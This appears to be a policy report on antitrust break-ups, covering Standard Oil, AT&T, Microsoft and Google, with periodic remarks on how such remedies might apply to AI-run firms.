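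As the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Standard Oil Co. v. United States* (1911), the trust agreement of January 1882 put about 40 companies under one management. Their shareholders handed their shares to nine trustees and received trust certificates in return. Someone who had owned a third of a Cleveland refinery now had a claim on a small part of the whole group's profits. The trustees voted all the shares and so controlled every company. Because the trustees were individuals, no corporation had to own shares in another, and no single company needed enough capital for the entire business.

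The trustees soon set up a Standard Oil Company of New York with a capital of $5 million, exactly the state's limit at the time. The match may be a coincidence, but the cap mattered little to a group that could form another company in a neighboring state. The owner of several AI-run firms could do the same by keeping each firm just under a cap and having one agent manage them all.

Ohio went to court to make its Standard Oil company justify taking part in the trust. On 2 March 1892 the state's supreme court declared the trust agreement void, both because the company had joined it and because it created an unlawful monopoly. The trustees then only appeared to dissolve the trust. According to the federal government's later complaint, they transferred their shares in 64 of the group's 84 companies to the other 20, which they still controlled. In 1897 Ohio's attorney general began contempt proceedings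 because the trust still existed.

Unlike Wells Fargo, which lost business every quarter until it satisfied the Federal Reserve, Standard Oil kept its whole business while it delayed. Meanwhile, New Jersey law offered its owners a better structure than a trust, the holding company. In January 1899 they amended the charter of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey so that it could hold shares in other companies, and raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million. The company issued $97.25 million of its own stock in exchange for shares in the rest of the group. Ohio's successful case had led the owners to put the group under a single holding company in another state.

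### The federal case

Only the national government could deal with a group spread over so many states. The Sherman Act of 1890 set no maximum size for firms, but it gave the government two prohibitions to enforce. Section 1 forbids contracts and combinations that restrain trade between states, and section 2 forbids monopolising any part of that trade.

The government sued in St. Louis on 15 November 1906, naming about 70 companies and partnerships and seven individuals, including Rockefeller. It accused them of obtaining secret discounts from railways, shutting rivals out of pipelines and cutting prices only where a rival was selling. It also said they spied on competitors, ran supposedly independent companies, and gave each subsidiary its own sales district so that none competed with another.

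Historians still argue about some of these charges. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* (2025) notes that railways often gave discounts to large shippers, whose steady traffic helped pay for the track. It also relies on a 1958 study by the economist John McGee, who found little evidence that Standard had driven rivals out of business by cutting prices and thought it had mostly bought them.

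The trial court ordered the group's dissolution in November 1909, and the Supreme Court upheld the order on 15 May 1911. In the Supreme Court's opinion, Chief Justice Edward White announced the rule of reason, under which the Sherman Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints of trade. The Court had ruled in 1897 that the Act's ban on "every" restraint covered reasonable ones too. Justice John Harlan agreed that Standard Oil had broken the law, but he accused the majority of rewriting a statute that only Congress could amend.

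White reasoned that uniting so many companies in one corporation raised a presumption that Standard Oil's owners meant to dominate the industry by means other than normal growth, and that their conduct since the 1870s confirmed it. Their slow compliance with the Ohio judgment counted against them. He did not hold that the company was too large, and in 1920 the Court ruled in favour of United States Steel, an even larger combination, saying that the Act did not forbid size as such. The states had meanwhile been abandoning their caps, so a corporation that grew by lawful means faced no general limit on its size.

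White's reasoning also determined the remedy. Usually, he wrote, a court could order a firm to stop its unlawful acts. But here the holding company was itself the violation, and restricting its conduct would have left its power intact. The Court therefore had to dissolve the combination and "neutralize" the power it had gained unlawfully. White added that the Act was meant to protect property rights, so he would not punish the shareholders by taking their assets.

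White also softened the order in two ways. The trial court had allowed 30 days for the dissolution, and the Supreme Court extended this to at least six months. The trial court had also banned the companies from interstate trade until they complied. White removed that ban because the public could not do without their oil in the meantime, a problem that makes it harder to threaten a firm with closure as it grows.

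### Separate companies with the same owners

The decree barred the New Jersey company from voting its shares in the subsidiaries or otherwise directing them, and barred the subsidiaries from paying it dividends. It allowed the company to distribute those shares to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so nobody had to find a buyer for a refinery or agree on its price. Someone who owned 10 percent of Standard Oil of New Jersey kept that stake and also received a tenth of the parent's stake in each subsidiary, including Standard Oil of Ohio and Standard Oil of California.

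The 1911 break-up is usually described as splitting Standard Oil into 34 companies, although Crandall (2001) counts 38 in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*. The split was simple because Standard Oil already consisted of separate corporations with their own plants and books. Crandall found 63 monopolisation cases between 1890 and 1996 that ended in the dissolution or forced sale of a business. Only three involved a single firm that had neither bought competitors nor conspired with them. An AI-run firm that had grown by copying its own agents would have no earlier company boundaries for a court to restore.

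The court in St. Louis had learned from the group's past manoeuvres, and its decree forbade the companies to recreate the monopoly through trustees, certificates covering several companies, transfers of property between potential competitors, or agreements on prices and output. But it did not require Rockefeller or any other shareholder to keep shares in only one company and sell the rest.

Common ownership weakens the incentive to compete. Suppose Standard Oil of Ohio could earn another $2 million a year by cutting its prices in Indiana, at a cost of $3 million to Standard Oil of Indiana. A shareholder who owned 10 percent of only the Ohio company would gain $200,000 from the price cut. One who owned 10 percent of both companies would lose $100,000 overall, and would prefer that the Ohio company not make the cut. The overlap in ownership shrank as people sold and bequeathed their shares,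 and ambitious managers may have competed anyway. If a court split an AI-run firm this way and every part kept the same agents, the parts would have common management as well as common owners.

The ten refining companies that Crandall counts among the successors were also unlikely to compete soon, because most were far from one another. Some had pipelines and a sales network, while Standard Oil of Kansas had neither. A planner who wanted competition would have put at least two complete companies in each region.

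A different split did not guarantee lower prices, however. In 1911 the courts also broke up the American Tobacco trust, dividing its leading cigarette brands among three companies that sold in the same national market. The three competed mainly through advertising. After inflation, ordinary American brands cost slightly more in 1913 than in 1910. Large shareholders of the old trust kept important positions in all three companies, so common ownership may have contributed there too.

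### Was the monopoly already fading?

Crandall argues that the break-up changed little because competitors were already overtaking Standard Oil. He had consulted for Microsoft, which was fighting a break-up order when he wrote, but either side can use his figures. Standard's share of American refining fell from 82 percent in 1899 to 64 percent in 1911, and its successors together had 50 percent in 1920. The share therefore fell by about 2.0 percent a year before the break-up and 2.7 percent a year afterwards. The comparison is rough because the 1899 and 1911 figures measure refining capacity, while the 1920 figure measures the crude oil that refineries used.

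Oil discoveries explain much of the earlier decline. Fields in California, the Gulf states, Kansas and Oklahoma produced 7 percent of the country's crude in 1899 and nearly two thirds in 1909. Standard had built its power on pipelines in the older eastern fields. The new fields were large enough for competitors such as Gulf Oil and the Texas Company, later Texaco, to build their own pipelines. Competitors near the Gulf could also ship oil by sea.

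Demand was changing as well. Standard had made most of its money from kerosene for lamps, and in the years before the break-up it still sold about 75 percent of the country's supply. But since 1899 its share of fuel oil, a faster-growing business, had dropped from 85 to 31 percent, and its share of gasoline from 85 to 66 percent.

The historian Joseph Pratt attributes part of this decline to Texas's own competition statutes, which he argues kept Standard from dominating the Gulf fields. Crandall objects that a Texas statute cannot explain Standard's weakness in other states. Whatever the cause, a firm that sells two thirds of a country's gasoline is still very powerful, and nobody in 1911 could be sure how fast Standard's share would keep falling.

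Crandall also tried to measure the effect of the break-up directly. He modelled the price and output of crude oil from 1889 to 1917, allowing for economic growth and the opening of the western fields, and checked whether either shifted after 1911. He found no clear effect on price. Output appeared to fall slightly, but the result was only marginally significant. He had 29 annual observations, only six of them after the break-up and some of those during the First World War, so the method could have missed a moderate effect. It also could not detect benefits that arrived after 1917.

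Gasoline prices are also hard to interpret. They nearly doubled between October 1911 and January 1913, although new competition would normally lower them. But they would probably have risen under the old company too, because drivers were buying cars much faster than refineries could increase the amount of gasoline they got from each barrel.

### What happened to the shareholders

If investors had expected the successors to compete away their profits, the break-up should have hurt the share price. Crandall compared Standard's monthly returns with those predicted from the wider stock market. The shares were 10.9 percent below the prediction in the month the government sued, but the shortfall narrowed to 5.8 percent within six months. The Supreme Court's decision cost shareholders only about 4 percent by August 1911.

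Standard Oil's shares rose sharply in 1912. According to Crandall, Burns (1977), in *The Competitive Effects of Trust-Busting*, found that the shares gained more after the decision than they had lost when the government announced its suit. Burns took this to mean that investors considered the decree harmless. Crandall thinks investors may simply have seen that the decree could not take away market power Standard had already lost. The consumer campaigner Nader, in *'Trustbusting' Helps Consumers*, writes that the value of shareholders' holdings rose 47 percent in the year after the break-up, compared with 7.6 percent for the Dow Jones average. Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million to more than $900 million by the end of 1913, according to the Cato Institute.

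Nader uses the shareholders' gains to argue that break-ups are good for investors as well as customers, while the Cato Institute cites Rockefeller's fortune as evidence that this one failed. The figures do not establish either claim, because a company can become more valuable because it still has a monopoly or because it is now better run. *Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak and colleagues, 2004) tested several explanations for Rockefeller's gains, including the boom in gasoline and the possibility that investors had undervalued a secretive company, and found that none fitted. It also found no statistically significant reaction in the share price to the main events of the case.

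The break-up divided control of the oil business, but its largest owner ended up three times as rich. The cause of that increase hardly matters to anyone worried about concentrated wealth. If a court split a large AI-run firm in the same way, its owners would keep everything they had and could use the dividends to build new firms.

### Slower changes

The better evidence for the break-up concerns new technology. William Burton, a chemist at the Indiana company, wanted to use thermal cracking on a large scale. This process used high temperatures to more than double the gasoline from a barrel of crude. Headquarters called the plan "foolhardy", and he got permission only after the Indiana company became independent. The other successors copied the process, and even outside competitors took out licences. The Cato Institute tells this story even though it thinks the Supreme Court decided the case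 wrongly.

Scherer's count of patents suggests that Burton's experience was not an isolated case. The number of American refining patents grew fastest before Standard Oil began absorbing its rivals, did not grow while it dominated the industry, and rose again after the break-up. Of the 443 refining patents issued from 1875 to 1899, at most 54 belonged to Standard companies. Standard's most celebrated process, which removed the foul-smelling sulphur from Ohio oil, began as the work of an independent chemist, Hermann Frasch, whose company and patent Standard bought. The growing market for gasoline would have encouraged inventors after 1911 anyway, so the later rise in patents is weaker evidence than the long stagnation before it.

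The steel industry offers a rough guide to what might have happened in oil without the break-up. Comanor and Scherer (1995), in *Rewriting History*, compared Standard Oil's successors with United States Steel, which the courts left whole, using productivity, profit margins and market shares from 1899 to 1939. At first the two industries performed similarly. By the 1930s, oil refiners were competing harder with each other, and the successors had stopped losing market share to other firms. United States Steel kept its prices high and steadily lost customers to smaller rivals, and the steel industry was badly prepared for foreign competition in the 1960s. Comanor and Scherer conclude that the break-up did little harm at first and considerable good in the long run.

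The comparison covers only two industries, and steel had no boom like the one cars brought to oil. But it includes the two decades that Crandall's model leaves out, and it fits what one would expect from companies that began with the same owners and separate territories. Splitting the firm made competition possible, but competition took perhaps 20 years to develop, which is a long time if the concern is a firm that can double in size every year.

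### Back together

The decree banned the successor companies from combining only if doing so would restrain trade or prolong the old monopoly, so they could merge once they were small enough relative to the market. In 1931 the court in St. Louis allowed Standard Oil of New York to merge with Vacuum Oil, another former subsidiary. The merged company eventually became Mobil, and Standard Oil of New Jersey became Exxon. The two merged in 1999 to form ExxonMobil, after federal regulators made them agree to sell more than 2,400 filling stations.

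Britain's BP took full ownership of Standard Oil of Ohio in 1987, merged with the former Standard Oil of Indiana in 1998, and bought ARCO, which had grown out of another Standard company, Atlantic Refining, in 2000. Standard Oil of California, now Chevron, stayed separate from both BP and ExxonMobil. By then the oil industry was worldwide, and even ExxonMobil had a far smaller share of its market than Standard Oil had in 1911.

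## What did the break-up of AT&T achieve, and how long did it last?

On 1 January 1984 AT&T, then the largest company in the world, handed its local telephone networks to seven new regional companies. The settlement separated the local monopoly from the competitive businesses that depended on it, whereas the Standard Oil decree had left most of the successor companies in separate territories. A federal judge enforced the separation for the next 12 years. Rivals gained ground in long-distance calls and telephone equipment, and inventors outside AT&T filed more patents. Congress ended the separation in 1996, and one of the regional companies bought AT&T in 2005.

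### One owner for the wires and the businesses that needed them

In 1983, AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, had $150 billion in assets, $69.4 billion in revenue and almost a million employees, according to Gilroy's *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture* (1984). Its 22 wholly owned local companies ran the wires into homes and offices, and its Long Lines division carried calls between states. Western Electric made the equipment, and Bell Laboratories did the research. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint*, which began the case in 1974, put the local companies' share of the country's telephones at 82 percent.

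AT&T considered itself a natural monopoly, a business that one firm can run more cheaply than several. It charged more than cost for long-distance calls and for service to businesses and cities, and used the surplus to keep local, home and rural service cheap. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* explains that AT&T feared rivals would take only the overcharged customers and leave it unable to subsidize the rest. The fear was reasonable, but it also gave AT&T a respectable reason to keep out all competitors.

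AT&T could hinder its long-distance rivals because it controlled the local wires. In 1969 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service between states, let a small company, MCI, sell private lines between St. Louis and Chicago. MCI could carry a call between the cities, but it needed AT&T's wires to reach the customer at each end. AT&T's local companies could charge MCI more than they charged Long Lines, AT&T's own long-distance division, or give it a worse connection. For ordinary long-distance calls, a rival's customers had to dial 22 or 23 digits, while AT&T's dialled 10 or 11.

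Makers of telephones had a similar problem. After the FCC ruled in 1968 that customers could attach their own equipment to the network, AT&T required them to use a protective device that it supplied. Harold Greene, the judge who heard the government's case, reviewed the evidence on these devices in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (Greene, 1983). The devices often arrived late and were overpriced, and AT&T required them for competitors' equipment but not for identical equipment of its own. When the FCC eventually replaced them with a certification system, the network kept working as before.

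Regulators had trouble proving that any one of these acts was abuse, because a slow connection might have an honest engineering cause and only AT&T's engineers knew the real one. Two former heads of the FCC bureau that regulated AT&T testified that the FCC had never been able to enforce the law against it. Greene also saw evidence that AT&T moved to a new tactic whenever regulators or courts blocked an old one. A detailed conduct rule would have missed the next tactic, and a broad one would have needed a large permanent staff to apply it. An AI-run firm that owned a city's only delivery depots could favour its own vans in the same way, and its agents could change each rival's delays and charges every hour.

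### The 1956 decree

The government first tried to break up the Bell System in 1949, when it sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, lobbied for AT&T. In 1953, according to a memorandum by AT&T's general counsel, Attorney General Herbert Brownell told him that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". The Secretary of Defense then sent Brownell a letter, drafted by AT&T, urging him to leave Western Electric with AT&T.

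The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The Bell System stayed whole, but AT&T was limited to regulated communications, and Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment the Bell System used. AT&T also had to license its patents. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues count 7,820 existing patents that became free to almost any applicant, about 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force (*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, 2017). AT&T could charge a reasonable royalty for later patents.

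Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by matching 4,533 Bell patents that predated the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. An inventor who builds on a patent has to cite it, so citations by other companies give a rough count of later inventions that used Bell's work. Both groups gained citations at the same rate until 1954. From 1955, when companies already expected the settlement, the Bell patents gained them faster. Citations rose by 17 percent over the first five years, with an increase of 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 percent among large, old companies.

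None of this increase came in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. A manufacturer could now use Bell's inventions for free, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. In other industries, the new firms could reach customers without AT&T's permission, and the decree kept AT&T from competing with them. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore later ranked the lawsuit among the most important events in the early semiconductor business because it spread the transistor, a Bell invention, to new companies.

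The decree therefore failed at its purpose but did a great deal of good by accident. It also shut AT&T out of the computer market. The company's managers barely noticed this restriction in 1956, but by 1981 they badly wanted to enter that market.

### Why AT&T agreed to split

The Justice Department sued AT&T again on 20 November 1974. Disputes between the lawyers halted the exchange of evidence for more than 30 months, and the trial did not open until January 1981. By then the two sides had sorted the case into 82 episodes, many large enough to be separate lawsuits. The government called almost 100 witnesses and AT&T about 250.

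Several departments in Ronald Reagan's new administration wanted the case dropped, again partly on grounds of national defence. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, refused. In September 1981 Greene rejected AT&T's request to dismiss the case and wrote that the government's evidence showed violations over a long period and that AT&T would now have to rebut it. AT&T's executives feared losing Western Electric, which they valued far more than the local companies, and they settled the case on 8 January 1982.

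AT&T agreed to give up local service but kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The new decree also released it from the 1956 restrictions, so it could sell computers. Most newspapers reported this as a victory for AT&T.

Greene still had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest. He approved it mainly because AT&T could not obstruct its rivals once it gave up the local wires. But he gave a second reason, that it was wrong "for this key industry to be within the control of one company". AT&T's managers had mostly been careful with their power, he wrote, but nobody could guarantee that their successors would be. This is very close to the argument for capping AI-run firms that have done nothing wrong. But Greene used it to support a settlement that AT&T had already signed, and he made no final ruling that AT&T had broken the law, so the opinion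 is weak authority for breaking up an unwilling firm because of its size.

### Dividing the Bell System

The decree divided assets by function. Equipment that handled local calls or connected them to long-distance carriers went to the local companies, and the rest went to AT&T. This rule settled the ownership of at least 80 percent of the assets with little argument.

The remaining 20 percent served both sides, and included buildings, cables, manholes and large switches. AT&T proposed to divide these by "reasonable" criteria that it would choose itself. Greene thought AT&T would be tempted to keep the best equipment, so he required that each item go to whichever side used it more. If local calls accounted for 70 percent of a switching centre's work, the local company got the building and could lease space to AT&T. The two sides could not own anything jointly.

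As in the Standard Oil break-up, the existing shareholders received shares in the new companies, so AT&T did not have to pay for what it kept. The transfers were made at book value, so the court did not have to appraise billions of dollars' worth of property. Greene also wrote into the decree AT&T's promise that the local companies would start with debts equal to about 45 percent of their capital, on terms typical of the old system's borrowing.

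Employees moved to whichever company took over their work. For 1984, Gilroy gives estimates of 373,000 employees and $34.3 billion in assets for the new AT&T. The regional companies ranged from 74,700 employees at Southwestern Bell to 99,100 at BellSouth, and each had between $15 billion and $21 billion in assets. They jointly owned a central research and engineering unit, Bell Communications Research, which expected to have about 8,000 employees by the end of the year.

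Two costs were harder to assign. The Bell System faced private lawsuits over its past conduct, and its companies would divide any damages in proportion to their net investment, regardless of which was at fault. The local companies also had to rebuild parts of their networks to give every long-distance carrier an equal connection. AT&T estimated the cost at $2.47 billion and expected the carriers to repay it through their fees for access to local lines. *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Greene, 1983), the opinion on the reorganisation plan, made AT&T liable for any shortfall that remained in 1994.

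The division took two years from the settlement, which is quick for a company of this size. The task was easier because a telephone line has a fixed place and an obvious use. An AI-run firm's agents, software and customer records might serve all its businesses at once, so a much larger share of its property could be disputed. But software can be copied for both sides, unlike the switches, each of which Greene had to award to one side.

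### What the regional companies could not do

The decree also imposed structural separation on the new companies to stop them from repeating AT&T's behaviour. They could not offer long-distance service, provide information services or manufacture telephone equipment. A general clause barred them from almost every other business except regulated local service.

Greene rejected some of the bans the parties proposed. He let the regional companies sell telephones made by others, because he saw little danger in it and AT&T needed a strong competitor. He also let them publish the Yellow Pages, whose profits helped to keep local bills down. California had claimed that its customers would otherwise pay $2 a month more. Greene added a seven-year ban on AT&T publishing news or other information electronically over its own lines.

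The bans had no fixed end. A regional company could escape a ban by showing that there was "no substantial possibility" that it could use its local monopoly to impede competition in the new market. The Justice Department promised to report every three years on whether the restrictions were still needed.

Its first report led to motions to remove them all, which Greene decided in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Greene, 1987). He kept the bans on long-distance service and manufacturing. According to Tech Monitor, a trade publication, he dropped the rules that required the companies to get his permission to buy businesses outside telecommunications and limited such businesses to 10 percent of turnover. In March 1988 he let the companies carry other firms' information services. *Regional Phone Firm Curbs Must Remain, Greene Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he told critics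 the remaining controls had to stay because the companies were still engaging in "anti-competitive" practices. After an appeals court told him to reconsider the ban on providing information services, he reluctantly lifted it in 1991.

Between these large rulings, companies steadily requested waivers, each of which would let a company into one particular venture. A request normally went to the Justice Department first and then to Greene, and competitors could object at both stages. By the early 1990s a contested request could take years. The scope of a ban could also be uncertain. After the 1987 ruling, Tech Monitor could not tell whether the long-distance ban would stop Nynex, the regional company for New York and New England, from completing a deal with Britain's Cable & Wireless.

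Unlike Wells Fargo, a regional company with a harmless proposal could do nothing to shorten the delay, and its competitors benefited from every month it lasted. One of those competitors was AT&T, which had lost its own local lines and now warned about the power they gave their owners. *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum*, by an AT&T lawyer, sets out how control of local lines had given the Bell companies both the ability and the incentive to shut out rivals. AT&T was a useful watchdog because it had a stake in stopping this behavior and knew from experience how it worked.

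In *The AT&T Settlement, Local Operating Companies, and the Contestability of Local Distribution*, Eli Noam of Columbia University argued that the settlement's main flaw was its strict confinement of the local companies. This kept seven rich and experienced firms out of markets that needed competitors. Greene argued that in long-distance service they would add little if they competed fairly, and could make large profits only by abusing their local monopolies. His argument is convincing for calls that began in a company's own territory, but much less so for a company in Texas that wanted to sell long-distance service in New York, where it owned no local wires.

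### The 1996 Act and the mergers

Congress replaced the decree with the Telecommunications Act of February 1996. A regional company could immediately offer long-distance service to customers outside its own territory. To offer it inside its territory, the company had to satisfy a 14-point checklist and persuade the FCC, one state at a time, that it had opened its local network to competitors. The first approval, for Bell Atlantic in New York, came in December 1999, and the last states followed in 2003.

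The checklist gave the regional companies a good reason to cooperate, since meeting it allowed them to offer long-distance service. But once a company had approval in a state, it had much less to gain from helping the rivals who used its lines, and regulators had to fall back on fines and conduct rules.

The decree had also barred AT&T from buying back the local companies. The Act set no limit on how many of the eight successors could combine, so mergers faced only ordinary review, and they began almost at once.

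| Company in 1984 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Southwestern Bell | Renamed SBC, then AT&T after it bought the old AT&T |
| Pacific Telesis | Bought by SBC, 1997 |
| Ameritech | Bought by SBC, 1999 |
| AT&T | Bought by SBC for $16 billion, 2005 |
| BellSouth | Bought by the renamed AT&T, 2006 |
| Bell Atlantic and Nynex | Merged in 1997; part of Verizon since 2000 |
| U.S. West | Now part of Lumen |

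Within 23 years of the break-up, five of its eight pieces were back under one owner. Verizon, which had absorbed two more, also bought MCI, whose complaints had helped start the case.

The new AT&T was much less dominant than the old one. It did not own the local wires in New York or Seattle, and by 2005 customers could also make calls over mobile or cable television networks. Regulators could still stop a merger, and the Justice Department moved to block AT&T's purchase of T-Mobile in 2011.

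### Prices and market shares

AT&T had about 85 percent of the long-distance market in the mid-1970s. By its own count it still had about 77 percent of revenue in 1981, but by the mid-1990s its share was little more than half. Long-distance charges also fell, though competition was only part of the reason. The FCC moved part of the cost of local lines from long-distance carriers to a fixed monthly charge on every customer, which would have made long-distance calls cheaper whoever owned the carriers.

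Local service became more expensive as the old subsidy shrank, and the Federal Judicial Center reports that customers were less satisfied with it in the years after the split. Businesses that made many long-distance calls probably gained a good deal, while pensioners who mostly made local calls may well have lost.

The change in the equipment market is easier to trace to the break-up. The local Bell companies no longer shared an owner with Western Electric, so they had no reason to favour it. They bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). Over about the same period, the number of American companies making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 to 403.

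An attempt to estimate the value of the lost monopoly is less persuasive. In *Monopoly Unveiled*, Hernández Trillo, Rodríguez-Caballero and Ventosa-Santaulària (2024) projected AT&T's stock market value from its course between 1971 and 1983. Its actual value after the break-up was about 65 percent below this projection, and they interpret the gap as the value of its market power. But AT&T's market value was bound to fall steeply even if its shareholders lost nothing, because it had just given them seven companies that held most of the Bell System's assets.

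### Innovation after the break-up

The best evidence in favour of the break-up concerns patents. Watzinger and Schnitzer used the narrow technology groups into which patent offices sort inventions. They treated a group as related to telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They compared the 232 groups that met this test with others in the same branch of technology where Bell had been less active or absent.

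The two sets moved together from 1970 until the settlement, then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the comparison, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 31 percent. That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all patents granted to American inventors. The new patents also covered a wider range of approaches within each field.

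Companies outside the Bell System produced the increase. Nearly two thirds of it came from firms that already held patents, and about half from firms that had already worked in the same branch of technology. These firms had the skills before 1982, which suggests they had lacked a market.

Access to customers after the break-up led to much more invention in telephone equipment, even though AT&T no longer had to license its new patents. The free patents of 1956 came without that access and had produced no extra invention in the field. This contrast is only suggestive, because the two studies use different measures and periods. Watzinger and Schnitzer also applied their method to Standard Oil and found that oil-related patents rose about 15 percent after 1911, which supports the older patent counts for that industry.

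The main doubt is about timing, because optical fibre, mobile telephones and personal computers were all spreading in the 1980s and might have set off a boom in telecommunications patents anyway. Comparing Bell's fields with neighbouring technologies removes any trend they shared, but not a boom confined to Bell's fields. The industry's research spending jumped after the break-up, so companies were probably doing more than patenting ideas they would previously have kept to themselves.

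### Bell Laboratories and the loss of scale

Critics of the break-up worried most about Bell Laboratories, where scientists had invented the transistor and the solar cell. AT&T argued that its researchers did so well because they worked beside a manufacturer and a telephone network. Greene thought this argument had considerable merit, and it was one reason he preferred a settlement that left the laboratories with Western Electric and the long-distance business.

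Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the break-up's effect on patenting by comparing Bell with a weighted combination of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that matched Bell's patent record up to 1981. After the break-up, Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this comparison predicted, a drop of 24 percent. But they filed about 16 more of the highly cited patents that usually mark important inventions. The estimated drop may be too large, because IBM makes up almost half of the comparison and may have patented more after the government abandoned its case against IBM on the day AT&T settled.

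The study ends in 1990, before the biggest changes. In 1996 AT&T spun off its equipment business as Lucent, along with most of Bell Laboratories. The regional companies had become reluctant to buy switches from a firm that competed with them. Lucent later merged with France's Alcatel, and the laboratories, which now belong to Nokia, never regained their old place in basic science. A regulated monopoly could recover the cost of research from telephone bills and wait decades for a result, and no company in a competitive market could easily do the same. But the monopoly could also hold back an invention. A Bell engineer invented an answering machine in 1934, and AT&T kept it secret for fear that people would make fewer calls if someone might record them.

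The split also made the phone system somewhat less efficient. In many places the regional companies built new switches because leasing part of AT&T's large ones would have cost more.

### Would competition have come anyway?

Microwave radio had already made it much cheaper to build a long-distance network, and AT&T was losing customers before the settlement. Sceptics such as Crandall argue that regulators could have required AT&T to connect its rivals on equal terms without breaking it up. Canada did something similar in 1992, when it opened long-distance service to competition without splitting up its telephone companies, and prices fell there too.

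This objection is serious because equal connections probably did more for long-distance competition than the change of ownership did. But Canada acted eight years after the American break-up, when regulators knew what an equal connection required and rivals had equipment ready to sell. In the United States, it had taken from 1968 to 1978 just to settle that AT&T had to accept competition. Under an equal-treatment rule alone, AT&T would still have had every reason to cheat, and the FCC would have had to catch it. Separate ownership took away AT&T's control of the local wires and removed most of the reason local companies had to favour it.

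New technology eventually weakened the local monopoly too, since a household with a mobile phone or a cable connection no longer needed the old telephone wire. For most people, that took until the early 2000s. The break-up was most useful in the two decades before then, when a rival could build its own line from St. Louis to Chicago but still needed Bell's local wires to reach customers at each end.

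## Could an AI company be broken up or confined to one line of business?

No American court has broken up a large technology company since AT&T gave up its local networks in 1984. A judge ordered Microsoft split in 2000, but an appeals court threw the order out a year later. Since September 2025, judges have twice refused to make Google sell part of its business, and Meta has kept Instagram and WhatsApp. An AI company would probably also avoid a break-up if the government sued it today, so separating the parts of the AI industry would most likely require a new law. Dividing an AI company would also be unusual because each successor could have a copy of its most valuable asset, the trained model.

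### The Microsoft order

The Justice Department tried a conduct rule on Microsoft first. Under a 1995 consent decree, Microsoft could not make computer manufacturers take a second product in order to get Windows, but it could still develop "integrated products". Microsoft then built its web browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows. The department went to court over this, Economides recounts in *United States v. Microsoft*, but in June 1998 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Microsoft and warned judges to be wary of second-guessing the design of high-tech products.

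By then the department had filed a much larger case accusing Microsoft of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson agreed on almost every point. After a hearing of little more than three hours, he ordered Microsoft on 7 June 2000 to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other software.

In June 2001 the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding that Microsoft had broken the law to keep its monopoly, but it rejected the break-up. Jackson had not heard evidence on whether a split would work, had barely explained his choice, and had talked to reporters during the case. The appeals judges also gave reasons that would apply to a more careful order. They noted that courts had mostly broken up companies that had grown by buying others, whereas Microsoft had always been a single business. They also wanted clearer evidence that the illegal conduct had caused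 the monopoly before a court dismantled the company. The Justice Department dropped the break-up and settled for conduct rules, the last of which expired in 2011.

### Google keeps Chrome and its ad exchange

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, largely by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, partly because Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to break the law and because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. Instead he banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for Google's Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

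Both sides have appealed. The government wants the D.C. Circuit to stop Google from sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Public Knowledge has asked the court to order the sale of Chrome after all. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

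The second Google case concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. Publishers manage their space with Google's ad server, and Google's exchange, AdX, auctions it to advertisers. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two together. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell both, but on 2 September 2026 Brinkema let Google keep them. According to the Department of Justice (2026), her order requires Google to connect both products to Prebid, an open-source alternative, and to send real-time bids from AdX to competing ad servers. The rules will last six years, as Google proposed, instead of the 15 the government wanted.

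*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), which is critical of the ruling, sets out Brinkema's reasons. She thought a break-up would be too complex and that rules on data sharing and connections could achieve the same result. She accepted Google's argument that courts do not order sales in tying cases. She also criticised the government for not securing a buyer, and thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway.

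The point about a buyer is the weakest of these, because interested companies had testified that they could not commit to a purchase before inspecting the business. A company can also be split without a buyer, as Standard Oil and AT&T were when they gave shares in the new companies to their existing shareholders. The risk of disruption is a better reason. Google estimated that the exchange handles 55 million requests per second, and many websites depend on the income, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026).

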